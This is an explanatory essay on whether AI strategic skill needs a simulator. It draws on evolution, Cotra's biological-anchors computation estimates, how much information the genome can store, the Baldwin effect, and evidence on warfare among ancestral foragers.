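Strategy is a less clear case than rocketry, because much of it resembles what our ancestors did. The argument also needs skills that people learned without a simulator or inherited knowledge. People learn chess and programming without inherited knowledge, but both offer most of what a simulator does. They show that people can master something new, but only with plenty of easily repeated practice.

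Nuclear deterrence is a closer fit for the argument, because no ancestor faced it and nobody has ever fought a nuclear war against an opponent who also had nuclear weapons. But parts of it are ancient, including threats, bluffs and the fear of looking weak. It's also hard to know whether anyone is good at it. The absence of nuclear war could be due to skill, to luck, or to weapons so frightening that leaders didn't need much skill. Any field with too little feedback to learn from has this problem, since we would need the same feedback to judge who had learned.

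Business is probably better evidence. No ancestor priced a subscription or managed a factory on another continent, and companies get measurable results within months or years. Luck affects those results too, but a founder's repeated success in different markets is hard to explain by luck alone, or by instincts for small-group rivalry.

### Chimpanzees and rival generals

Chimpanzees have been under natural selection for exactly as long as humans since the two lines separated, and they too live among rivals and allies. If a large amount of ancestral competition were enough to make good strategists, chimpanzees should be about as good as people. They have had a similar number of generations, so the 280,000 in the earlier estimate can't explain why humans are better. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates the two species, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with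 the same basic brain.

The comparison rules out the amount of evolutionary training as an explanation, but not its content. Two copies of AlphaZero that played the same number of games, one at chess and the other at checkers, would end up with different skills. Likewise, humans may have competed in ways that chimpanzees did not. A small genetic change could also have improved people's inherited sense of what others are thinking rather than their general ability to learn.

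Rival human strategists have even more ancestry in common. Napoleon routed the Prussian army in 1806, and nine years later a reformed Prussian army helped to defeat him at Waterloo. Allies and luck contributed a lot, but nine years was too short for evolution to have made the difference. An inheritance that two commanders share can't explain why one beats the other. The explanation has to be something that differs between them, such as their experience, their teachers, their armies or the few genes they don't share.

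The argument from rivals explains little about how both commanders became competent. If two identical copies of AlphaZero play each other, their shared training can't explain which wins, but without it both would play like beginners. A machine without such training is in the beginner's position. So the argument counts against attributing a particular general's brilliance to evolution, but it doesn't show that a learner could do without a shared inheritance.

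### Whether a learner needs people to imitate

If evolution built only a learner, the learner still has to acquire its knowledge. Byrnes claimed that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would yield simulations able to do everything people do, including inventing science and running large companies. A commenter on LessWrong objected that even the right algorithm would be useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it with the active help of adults.

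Byrnes answered that bright, energetic people can teach themselves mathematics or engineering from a library or the internet. The commenter replied that those people had still learned language and countless habits from adults, and that other people had written the books. Some brilliant people had little schooling, but the commenter knew of none who had been feral children.

Byrnes changed his wording from "would" to "could", accepting that a simulation would need a suitable environment. He doesn't think one would be hard to provide, and suggests that some blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably be enough.

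The feral children support the commenter's point that a human brain needs other people, although such children are deprived of so much that it's hard to isolate the effect of having no one to imitate. Their cases don't show that a strategist needs a simulator, or that evolution supplied any strategy. But if adults and books are essential, a general's dozen battles are again only part of the training, and much of the rest comes from culture.

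Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem in how culture began, since early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. The commenter thought language probably took centuries or millennia to develop, so it would be unreasonable to expect an algorithm to invent a language without a comparable amount of time.

Byrnes disagreed, and gave Nicaraguan Sign Language as his example. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had mostly communicated with their families through improvised gestures. The children developed a shared sign language, and younger children who joined them made its grammar more elaborate. Nobody had taught them a grammatical language to copy. This is strong evidence that a group of learners can create something complex without a finished example, and in years instead of millennia,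 though it doesn't show that one child could do it alone.

Language is weaker evidence than mathematics or programming that evolution supplied only a general learning method. Sutskever groups all three as skills that evolution probably didn't prepare people for in detail. But people have been talking for far longer than they have been programming, and children everywhere learn to talk, so language is one of the likelier places to find a specialised inherited prior. Such a prior may be why the Nicaraguan children created a grammar so quickly.

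The children also had excellent feedback. A child who signs to a friend can see at once whether the friend has understood, and can try again right away if not. Someone learning to command an army or run an economy has to wait much longer to find out whether a decision worked, and a mistake can ruin other people's lives.

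## The case that real-world feedback can replace a simulator

Our ancestors also waited a long time for feedback, and many died of their mistakes. If natural selection and past conflict still made people good strategists, then strategic skill can develop without a simulator. So anyone who attributes human strategic skill to this earlier training, even to defend the simulator objection, gives up the strong version of that objection, which says that such skill requires a simulator.

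### What the rejoinder concedes

The reasoning has six steps.

1. Some people are capable strategists.
2. They owe much of their skill to natural selection and past conflict, as the rejoinder claims.
3. That training took place in the real world. The fights, alliances and betrayals had real consequences, and nobody could start them again.
4. So real-world feedback can produce strategic skill of human quality without a simulator.
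5. Human quality isn't an obvious ceiling. The best strategists on Earth were once apes, and the same process went on to produce better ones.
6. So a learner doesn't need a simulator to surpass the best existing strategists.

The fifth step is the weakest, since human strategists don't show that real-world feedback can produce skill beyond the human level. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that feedback stopped being enough at about our level, and the lack of a simulator gives no reason to expect this, since our ancestors lacked one too.

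The strong version also has a problem whether evolution and history contributed a little or a lot to human strategic skill. If they contributed little, people learn strategy mostly within their lifetimes and are a counterexample after all. If they contributed a lot, then much of that skill came from real-world feedback.

A simulator is a copy of an environment in which failure does little harm and the learner can start again. Nature could be called a simulator in a looser sense. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) remark in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that evolution had a physically realistic environment "for free", which a programmer would have to build. But if the real world counts as a simulator, every army and company already has one, and the objection that a simulator is missing disappears.

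Play is a better candidate for a simulator. Young chimpanzees wrestle and children fight pretend battles, so some ancestral practice was low-stakes and repeatable. Play may have made the training more efficient, but natural selection could favour useful kinds of play only through their effects on survival and reproduction.

The practical version survives all this, and the human example could even support it.

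### Real conflict as a training ground

Natural selection and recorded conflict had only some of the six properties that AlphaZero's chess simulator had.

| Property | Natural selection | Recorded wars and rivalries |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One result per generation, about 25 years | Months to decades |
| Low cost of failure | No: death or childlessness | No: death, ruin or conquest |
| Restarts | None | None |
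| Parallel runs | Thousands of lives or more at once | Many states and factions at once |
| Faithful rules | Perfect | Perfect, though weapons and institutions keep changing |
| Clear score | Surviving offspring, which depend heavily on luck | Victory or survival, which depend heavily on wealth and geography |

Natural selection produced strategists even though it was slow, had high-stakes failures and couldn't restart, so speed, low-stakes failure and restarts aren't strictly necessary. Its success doesn't show whether parallel runs or faithful rules are necessary, because it had both.

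The large number of lives lived in parallel probably explains how a process as crude as evolution could work. A skilled strategist may die of a fever while a poor one raises six children. Suppose people average two surviving children, with ordinary random variation, and slightly better judges of allies average 1% more. Averaged over about 5,000 lives, that advantage would be as large as the typical error due to luck. No individual could learn from such a weak signal, but selection can act on it across a population of thousands that passes small improvements to the next generation.

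The process therefore needed many lives. The earlier illustration for the human branch came to 280,000 generations and 2.8 billion lives over 7 million years, or about 64 lives for every game in AlphaZero's chess training. But those lives ended at roughly one a day, while AlphaZero finished about 1,400 games a second. A company that needed 280,000 rounds of feedback and got one each quarter would wait 70,000 years.

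The total amount of training depends heavily on where the count starts. Five thousand years of recorded history span only about 200 generations, and most of the change in that time came from culture, which can change much faster than genes. If we count from the first nervous systems, the training took more than half a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Most of them contributed to human strategy only indirectly, through the evolution of basic organs such as eyes and the gut.

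### Putting a number on evolution's computation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the report's six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra multiplied three rough numbers:

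10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second each = 10⁴¹ operations

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. The 10⁴ figure is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because Cotra thought our average ancestor over that period was probably about that simple.

Cotra also calculated a lifetime anchor. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. The evolution anchor corresponds to the outer loop and the lifetime anchor to the inner loop. A machine that has to repeat the work of evolution needs 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one that only has to repeat one person's learning. Whether evolution trained strategists or only built a good learner could therefore make an enormous difference to how much computation is needed.

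Cotra was sceptical of both anchors and gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight in the forecast. Engineers could probably do better than evolution by using smaller populations and less noisy measures of success. But Cotra also estimated about a 10% chance that even 10⁴¹ operations would be too few with the methods of 2020.

The main criticism is that the anchor includes the animals' brains but not their world. A program that repeated evolution would also have to simulate food, weather, bodies and terrain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation this would add. A fairly simple environment would hardly change the total, but simulating every molecule on Earth would raise it to about 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could still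 produce intelligence, and made little progress.

They then made a second estimate from the energy Earth has received from the Sun. If living things turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human body does, the total would be about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, a fifth of Cotra's figure. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the result depends so much on the assumed efficiency. At the theoretical limit, the same method gives about 10⁴⁵.

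For the simulator objection, the missing environment matters more than the exact total. Repeating evolution requires a simulated world only if it happens inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom consider putting evolving machines into robot bodies instead. The real world would then supply the environment without modelling errors, but the robots would have to live in real time, and important evolutionary steps might take millions of years. A simulator saves time but needs a lot of computation, and it might represent the world inaccurately.

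The 2020 anchor is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra's overall forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which is much too late according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review. Training methods became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed they would improve by about 30% a year. The review adds that removing the most extreme anchors would have changed the forecast very little. It estimates that training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations and that the computation used in training has since grown by a factor of 3.6 each year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 500 trillion times fewer than the evolution anchor.

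AI systems have become very capable with far less computation than evolution used. But they learned from human writing, which contains much of what people worked out over thousands of years. Some of the reduction in computation comes from better methods and some from this writing, and nobody knows how much comes from each.

### Possible at what price?

Human strategists may show that real-world feedback can produce strategic skill. But the process that produced them took millions of years and billions of deaths, so their example doesn't show that anyone could use it in practice.

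I think this objection largely succeeds on the practical question of whether an AI could be trained without a simulator. Nobody chose to sacrifice lives to teach humans strategy, but a government that trained an AI through real wars would be choosing to sacrifice them. It would also need results before the next election or war. The human example would do much more to support real-world feedback if we could show that most of the time and deaths involved were unnecessary.

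The estimate might even be too low. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human level, and most planets with life end up with human-level minds. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such minds. In either case, the inhabitants of a successful planet would see that intelligence had evolved there, and nobody would be around to observe the failures. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only reach observers who exist to see it.

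If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, for example, the expected computation per success is a million times what evolution used on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate that effects of this kind could raise the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to as many as 10⁴⁷ operations.

### Clever octopuses and lucky planets

How much we should worry depends partly on an unsettled philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

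Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more people, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

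If we accept the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence about biology. If we use the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from evolution's success on Earth how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we need other evidence.

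Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities independently, is useful evidence here because observers could exist on a planet without clever octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our lineage separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, yet a crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows also deceive one another to protect hidden food from thieves, a simple strategy that evolved separately from ours.

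Memory, tool use and simple deception are therefore probably not freak results. It's less clear that human-level strategy isn't. Slides by Shulman list three possibilities that the animals leave open:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- The step from crow or chimpanzee to human is very hard.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

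The fact that no other animal has reached our level is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Our species has outlived every other human species.

The timing of evolution also limits how many very unlikely steps it could have included. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several very difficult locks, and we only hear about burglars who succeed. In those rare successes, each lock takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, out of a total of roughly 5.5 billion. If the gaps between evolution's very unlikely steps are about as long as the time that remains, there can't have been many. Shulman and Bostrom put the number below eight, with at most one in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated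 from those of chimpanzees.

A single such step could still make humans extraordinarily lucky. But the model rules out a long series of lucky breaks while, according to the social brain hypothesis, human rivals were making one another cleverer. The model is a reasonable guide rather than a measurement, because it assumes that unlikely steps have to happen in order and are permanent.

This kind of luck also can't explain everything. Observers have to be clever enough to wonder about their origins, but they don't have to be good at commanding fleets or running central banks. If people learned those skills from real events, the selection effect doesn't explain their success. Survivorship is still a smaller problem, since we hear more about the states and companies that lasted.

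### Leaving out the waste

Engineers don't need to copy natural selection. According to Shulman and Bostrom, much of it did nothing to increase intelligence. Immune systems and parasites competed endlessly, and mutations that had killed before kept reappearing. In very dangerous places, animals died too young to benefit much from better learning. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this could, for all anyone knows, save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation.

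That range is too wide to show whether the remaining computation would be feasible. Savings of five orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to 10³⁶, still far too many to run, while savings of 25 would leave 10¹⁶, fewer than a current graphics chip performs in a minute. Training a strategist must take far more than 10¹⁶ operations, so savings that large can't apply to Cotra's total.

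A more concrete advantage of digital agents is that their knowledge can be copied. When human experts die, most of their skill is lost because others have learned only part of it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, points out that people could copy an experienced digital agent and let the copies keep learning. If a thousand copies each handled different negotiations and shared the lessons, they would gain a thousand years of experience in one year.

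Neither efficient learning nor running many copies of a learner makes an individual outcome arrive sooner. A ten-year industrial policy still takes ten years to show its full results. A thousand copies can learn from a thousand negotiations at once, but there aren't a thousand similar wars to learn from. Efficient learning reduces the number of real trials a learner needs, which helps most where trials are short and plentiful.

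### An era of experience

David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, now argues for training AI on real outcomes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept part of the simulator objection. They write that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. In their account, language models then gained breadth by imitating people but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They expect the next generation of agents to regain that ability by learning mainly from the results of their own actions.

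Unlike a typical chatbot, which starts afresh with each conversation, such an agent would keep learning over months or years. It would also act through computers, instruments and robots, not just talk. Its rewards would come from results rather than from an expert's opinion of its plans. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by someone who ate the cake, not by an expert who read the recipe.

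An expert who grades strategic plans in advance will mark down any good idea they don't understand. AlphaZero could discover moves that grandmasters would have rejected, because the result of the game determined its reward. Silver and Sutton list profit, sales and economic indicators among the real-world measures that could determine reward in the same way. They suggest using user feedback to adjust which measures count and how much, so that the reward keeps matching what the user wants.

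They also argue against relying on human records alone. An AI trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world. An AI trained only on generals' memoirs could likewise inherit their mistakes, with no way to identify them.

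The essay is a proposal, though, and its best evidence comes from mathematics, which resembles chess more than war. The DeepMind program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is fast, exact and cheap to run, and the program can try again as often as needed. Silver and Sutton's examples from ordinary life, such as a health assistant that monitors sleep, would get feedback within days or months and could do limited harm. These examples leave open whether experiments with real outcomes support the idea more broadly.

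Sutton goes further in the Sequoia interview and rejects artificial training data altogether. He argues that the world is so much more complex than any program that a simulation of it will always be tiny and wrong in ways that matter. He gives the example of other people's minds, which a simulator of politics or business would model worst.

The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust the system for real roads. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match the real world. Javed would rather have the agent build and correct its own simulator by learning a world model from experience, and then practise inside it, as Silver and Sutton also propose.

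Even the strongest advocates of real-world feedback want their agents to practise in something like a simulator, but one that the agent builds and corrects from real events. This could greatly reduce the number of real trials, but Bengio's worry about the difference between a true model and a learned one applies here too. An agent could rehearse a trade negotiation thousands of times against its own model of the other government, but it would find out how that government really behaves only in the actual talks.

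## How much about strategy a genome can store

Billions of people and earlier apes competed before any modern strategist was born, but their experience could help that strategist only if something passed it on. Before language, it was passed on mainly through DNA. A genome holds a limited amount of information and natural selection adds to it slowly, which limits how much about strategy people could have inherited.

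### A small file for a large brain

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of it probably has little effect on the body. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, estimate that at least 7% is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually leave an organism with fewer offspring. They start from a slightly lower total of 700 megabytes, so 7% is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 average English books. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%, or about 110 megabytes.

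The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and 250,000 times those 49 megabytes. Recording which neuron each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, because the brain has some 86 billion neurons. The same DNA also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system.

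A genome therefore can't store a trained brain synapse by synapse, the way a file of parameters stores a trained AlphaZero, as Byrnes also argues. But it can store short rules that each determine a huge number of connections. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron. A table of which types connect to which has a million yes-or-no entries and fits in 125 kilobytes, and the same table works whether there are a thousand neurons of each type or a hundred million. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, points out that all organisms encode their bodies indirectly, through a network that controls which genes are active, and that a direct code would scale poorly to complicated bodies.

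Short rules can describe only patterns with some regularity. A short rule could make people watch faces closely or feel alarm at being left out of a group, but it could not record that a particular clan broke a promise at a particular river, because nothing else about the brain or the world predicts that fact. So if people inherited anything about strategy, it should consist of drives, biases and habits of attention rather than records of past campaigns. Some of these need very little space. In the simplest version of Johnson and Fowler's model, the overconfidence bias k has three possible values, so recording it takes about 1.6 bits.

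Even 49 megabytes may be an overestimate of what selection has stored. Peck and Waxman show why by applying a standard model of evolution to a genome of 5 million sites, about the size of a bacterium's. If each site affects survival independently, selection eventually produces the best version of every site, changing about three-quarters of a random starting sequence. If the effect of every site depends on all the others, the population stops improving after about 17 changes, because any further single change is harmful. Every site is then under purifying selection, so counting two bits per site gives 10 million bits, even though selection made only those 17 or so changes. Real genomes presumably fall between these extremes.

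### One bit a generation, or thousands

The usual estimate of how fast selection adds information starts from deaths. If a population doubles each generation and half of the young die before they breed, selection could add about one bit per generation if fitness alone decided which half died. A win or a loss likewise gives a game-playing program at most one bit. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 children, two of whom survive. Getting from 16 to two takes three halvings, so the limit is three bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) gives the general limit as log₂(n/2) bits per generation for couples with n children. Luck also affects who survives, so the real rate must be lower.

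The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a stricter figure in his 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He calculated the rate from the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His standard value for that loss gives about 0.29 bits a generation. At this rate, higher animals would have accumulated about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

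The physicist David MacKay got a much higher answer for species that reproduce sexually, in a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook. His model treats the genome as G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains up to roughly one bit a generation.

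Sex changes the result because it keeps producing variety. In a random starting population, the average individual has G/2 good bits, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread) of √G/2. The average member of the fitter half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so removing the other half raises the average by about 0.4√G good bits. The survivors then mix their genes, which restores most of the spread, so selection can add on the order of √G bits each generation.

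At one bit a generation, the 280,000 generations of the human branch add up to 280,000 bits, which is 35 kilobytes, or about a seventeenth of an average book. With sex, and with G at the full 6 billion bits, √G is about 77,000 and the total comes to almost 22 billion bits, more than three times what the genome can hold. If only the 49 megabytes under purifying selection count, sexual reproduction could fill them in about 20,000 generations, or half a million years. MacKay's two rates differ by a factor of 77,000, but the amounts they could have stored in those 49 megabytes differ by a factor of only about 1,400.

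Worden considers the higher figure irrelevant to any living species because it holds only if good genes add up independently. A protein must fold correctly to work, and its fold depends on its sequence in a very complicated way. The cells in a nerve circuit must also connect to the right partners, so one wrong detail can spoil many right ones.

He also gives the example of a new way of evading predators that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It could evolve in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, about one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and this type takes about 130 generations to become half the population. All ten stages would take 1,300 generations, or over 30,000 years for people, which is a rate of only 0.03 bits a generation.

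The example is less decisive than it looks because it follows only one innovation at a time. Sex lets separate improvements spread through a population together and end up in the same individuals, even if it doesn't speed up the spread of any one of them. Worden's objection that fitness effects often multiply instead of adding is also weak when each gene has a small effect, since 1.01 × 1.01 is almost 1.02. It is much stronger when several parts have to be right at once, as they probably do in a complicated neural circuit.

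Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution from what mutation and chance would have produced. In one generation, a population can gain at most

k × N × C bits

Here N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents, and C measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. The early limits lacked the factor N, which can be very large. But a population can get near the new limit only if selection on each gene is weak.

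One of their simulations shows that weak selection can still store a lot of information. It had 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that each slightly affected the same trait. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, but 88 bits in total, and this required only very small differences in individuals' chances of reproducing. The genes' effects on fitness multiplied in this simulation, so a large total doesn't depend on the effects simply adding up, as they do in MacKay's model.

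For a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits a generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because strong selection is less efficient and some selection was probably strong. They also think changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

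Reversals may be a particular problem for strategy, because selection may remove some of what it added earlier as rivals adapt to one another. Abilities that stay useful whatever rivals do, such as remembering who broke a promise, would build up more reliably.

### What the human line could have added

Only part of any gain in information goes into the brain. For illustration, Worden supposes that the brain gains a tenth of a bit per generation. The table compares this rate with the others.

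| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 280,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 28,000 bits (3.5 kilobytes) |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 81,000 bits (10 kilobytes) |
| MacKay, mutation only | 1 | 280,000 bits (35 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues, upper limit with the values above | 600 | 168 million bits (21 megabytes) |
| MacKay, with sex | 77,000 | 22 billion bits (more than the genome can hold) |

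Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains became complex. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits. The human brain has been growing quickly for only about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations, so at the same rate it gained about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Even allowing for faster gains, Worden concludes that the human brain has at most a few percent more design information than the brains of other primates, which would mean that people mainly have more of the same circuits.

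If the low rates are right, evolution can't have given humans a large stock of strategies that chimpanzees lack, which fits Byrnes's view that little evolution separates the two species. But people could still have inherited a good deal about strategy. Even 28,000 bits could encode more than 17,000 settings with three values each, like k, and a few dozen well-chosen settings could influence how someone treats every rival and ally. The totals also leave out whatever humans and chimpanzees both inherited from earlier apes, which presumably had to deal with rivals too.

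The high rates support the trained-humans view less than they seem to, because they are upper limits and selection also adapted people to disease, diet and climate. Even if the genome had room for megabytes of new information, all of it could have gone to the immune system.

### How a few inherited bits can shorten learning

The value of an inherited bit depends on how much searching it saves. A learner guessing the right combination of 20 yes-or-no settings faces 1,048,576 possibilities. If ten of the settings are correct at birth, only 1,024 possibilities remain, so those ten bits make the search about a thousand times shorter.

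Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this problem in 1987, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small network. A gene could make its connection present, make it absent or leave it open. Only one combination of connections was useful, and a network with 19 of the 20 right did no better than one with none right. During its life, an individual could guess at its open connections 1,000 times. The sooner it found the right combination, the more offspring it was likely to have.

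Without learning, a random individual has about one chance in a million of having every connection right, and selection has nothing to favour until one does. Learning makes success much more likely. At the start, half of the genes left their connections open to learning, a quarter set them as present and a quarter set them as absent. On average, about three individuals in the first thousand therefore had no wrong connections and could guess the rest with luck. Individuals with fewer connections left to guess tended to succeed sooner and had more offspring. Over the generations, the wrong settings disappeared and right settings replaced many of the open ones.

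Nothing an individual learned entered its genes, but learning still helped evolution by giving an advantage to individuals born with nearly all the right connections. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Many connections stayed open to learning, because being born with the last few gives little advantage to an individual who can learn them quickly.

This suggests that selection should build in the strategy people can't safely learn by trial, such as caution around a stronger rival, and leave open what they can quickly learn from companions. A general might then inherit mostly ways of avoiding disasters and learn the skills for winning from experience.

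The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks animals inherit much more than Byrnes believes they do. *A Critique of Pure Learning* argues that much of what animals do comes from behaviour programs present at birth, not from clever learning methods, and that highly structured wiring lets young animals learn very quickly from few examples. If Zador is right, engineers who want machines to learn as fast as people should pay more attention to how a network is wired before training.

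Simple animals provide some support. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, note that much of a fruit fly's wiring is the same from one fly to the next, and describe a simulated worm that needed less data to learn to swim when researchers gave it a real worm's wiring. But the real worm has only 302 neurons, and its genome can easily store every connection between them. The simulation shows that good wiring helps a learner, but not that a human genome could specify wiring that good.

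In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues addressed the problem of space by using a small neural network as a stand-in for the genome. Given labels for two neurons in a much larger network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them. Because of its size, it could store patterns in the wiring but not every detail. This method compressed several standard kinds of network by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, large networks rebuilt from the small ones could perform nearly as well as fully trained networks. On complex problems, the compressed wiring also helped networks learn new tasks.

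This is good evidence that a short code can hold a useful skill. For comparison, a genome would need at least 17,000-fold compression to hold even one bit for every human synapse. But the small network learned its patterns from trained networks, and Midler and Vazquez object that this passes acquired knowledge from one generation to the next. Animals' genes don't record what their brains have learned. The experiment shows what a genome could contain, but not how natural selection could have produced it.

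In an experiment by Midler and Vazquez, each network trained briefly on a task, and its score after training affected its chance of becoming a parent. Its offspring inherited the connection strengths it had before training, with small random changes, so they did not inherit what it had learned. On a pole-balancing task, 2,000 generations produced a network that kept the pole up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than an untrained one. But the evolved network chose the same direction as successful networks more often than chance would explain.

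The result was clearer in a second task, where networks had to match things with their attributes, such as a canary with flying and singing. Evolution alone again didn't improve performance, even after 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained the networks, the evolved ones reached over 99% accuracy in 148 passes through the data, while those that hadn't evolved needed 1,597.

The evolved networks learned almost 11 times faster, but evolving them took a lot of training. Each generation had 100 networks that each trained for 100 passes, so 4,000 generations used 40 million passes. Evolution saved each later network about 1,450 passes, so the savings would exceed the training used only after nearly 28,000 networks had benefited. An inherited advantage can easily spread to that many individuals in nature, and an AI developer can copy a network as often as needed.

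Reviewers at the journal eLife called the experiment's evidence incomplete. One wanted a comparison without selection, to check whether brief training and random changes would have worked just as well. Another suspected that the evolved networks had only learned to represent all the items more distinctly, which would make this task easy without capturing anything about its structure. The offspring networks also inherited every connection strength, which the human genome has no room to store.

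### Tasks without an opponent

In all of these experiments, the task stayed the same while the network learned. Hinton and Nowlan's winning combination never changed, and neither did the physics of balancing a pole. A human rival, however, might change tactics in response to what the learner does. An inherited habit that works against most opponents, such as always retaliating, becomes a weakness once one of them learns to provoke it. So the experiments leave open whether evolution can store something compact that helps against opponents who adapt, or that helps a learner judge which allies to trust.

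One of the eLife reviewers suggested evolving networks on many survival-related tasks and then testing how fast they learned a particular one. A version for strategy would evolve networks on many games with different rivals and partners, then test them on a contest that no earlier generation had played. If they learned it much faster than networks that had evolved on physical tasks, they would probably have inherited something specific to strategy. If both groups learned equally fast, it would be more likely that evolution had improved their learning in general.

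The genome figures put an upper limit on how much information people could have inherited, but they don't show which abilities that information supports. A kilobyte of new brain design could contain dozens of instincts for dealing with rivals, or it could make people better at learning anything.

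## Whether conflict shaped human minds

Natural selection can build an ability into the brain only if people who have more of it tend to raise more children. It could have given people some inborn skill at strategy if our ancestors' success often depended on outfighting or outwitting rivals. If their success depended mostly on finding food, avoiding disease and getting along with the neighbours, then evolution mainly trained people for those tasks instead.

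### How often foragers killed their neighbours

Humans were hunter-gatherers for nearly all of their history, so evidence about ancestral war comes from old skeletons and accounts of more recent foragers. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes a heated dispute between researchers who think war is ancient and probably affected human evolution and those who think it is recent.

The best-known estimate of deaths from war comes from the economist Samuel Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* Bowles combined 15 estimates from burial sites with eight from accounts of forager societies and found that war caused about 14% of deaths on average. He counted as war any attack, including an ambush, in which members of one group join forces to hurt someone in another. The estimates vary widely. War caused 46% of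 deaths at one burial site in Nubia, 3% at another nearby and none at Gobero in Niger.

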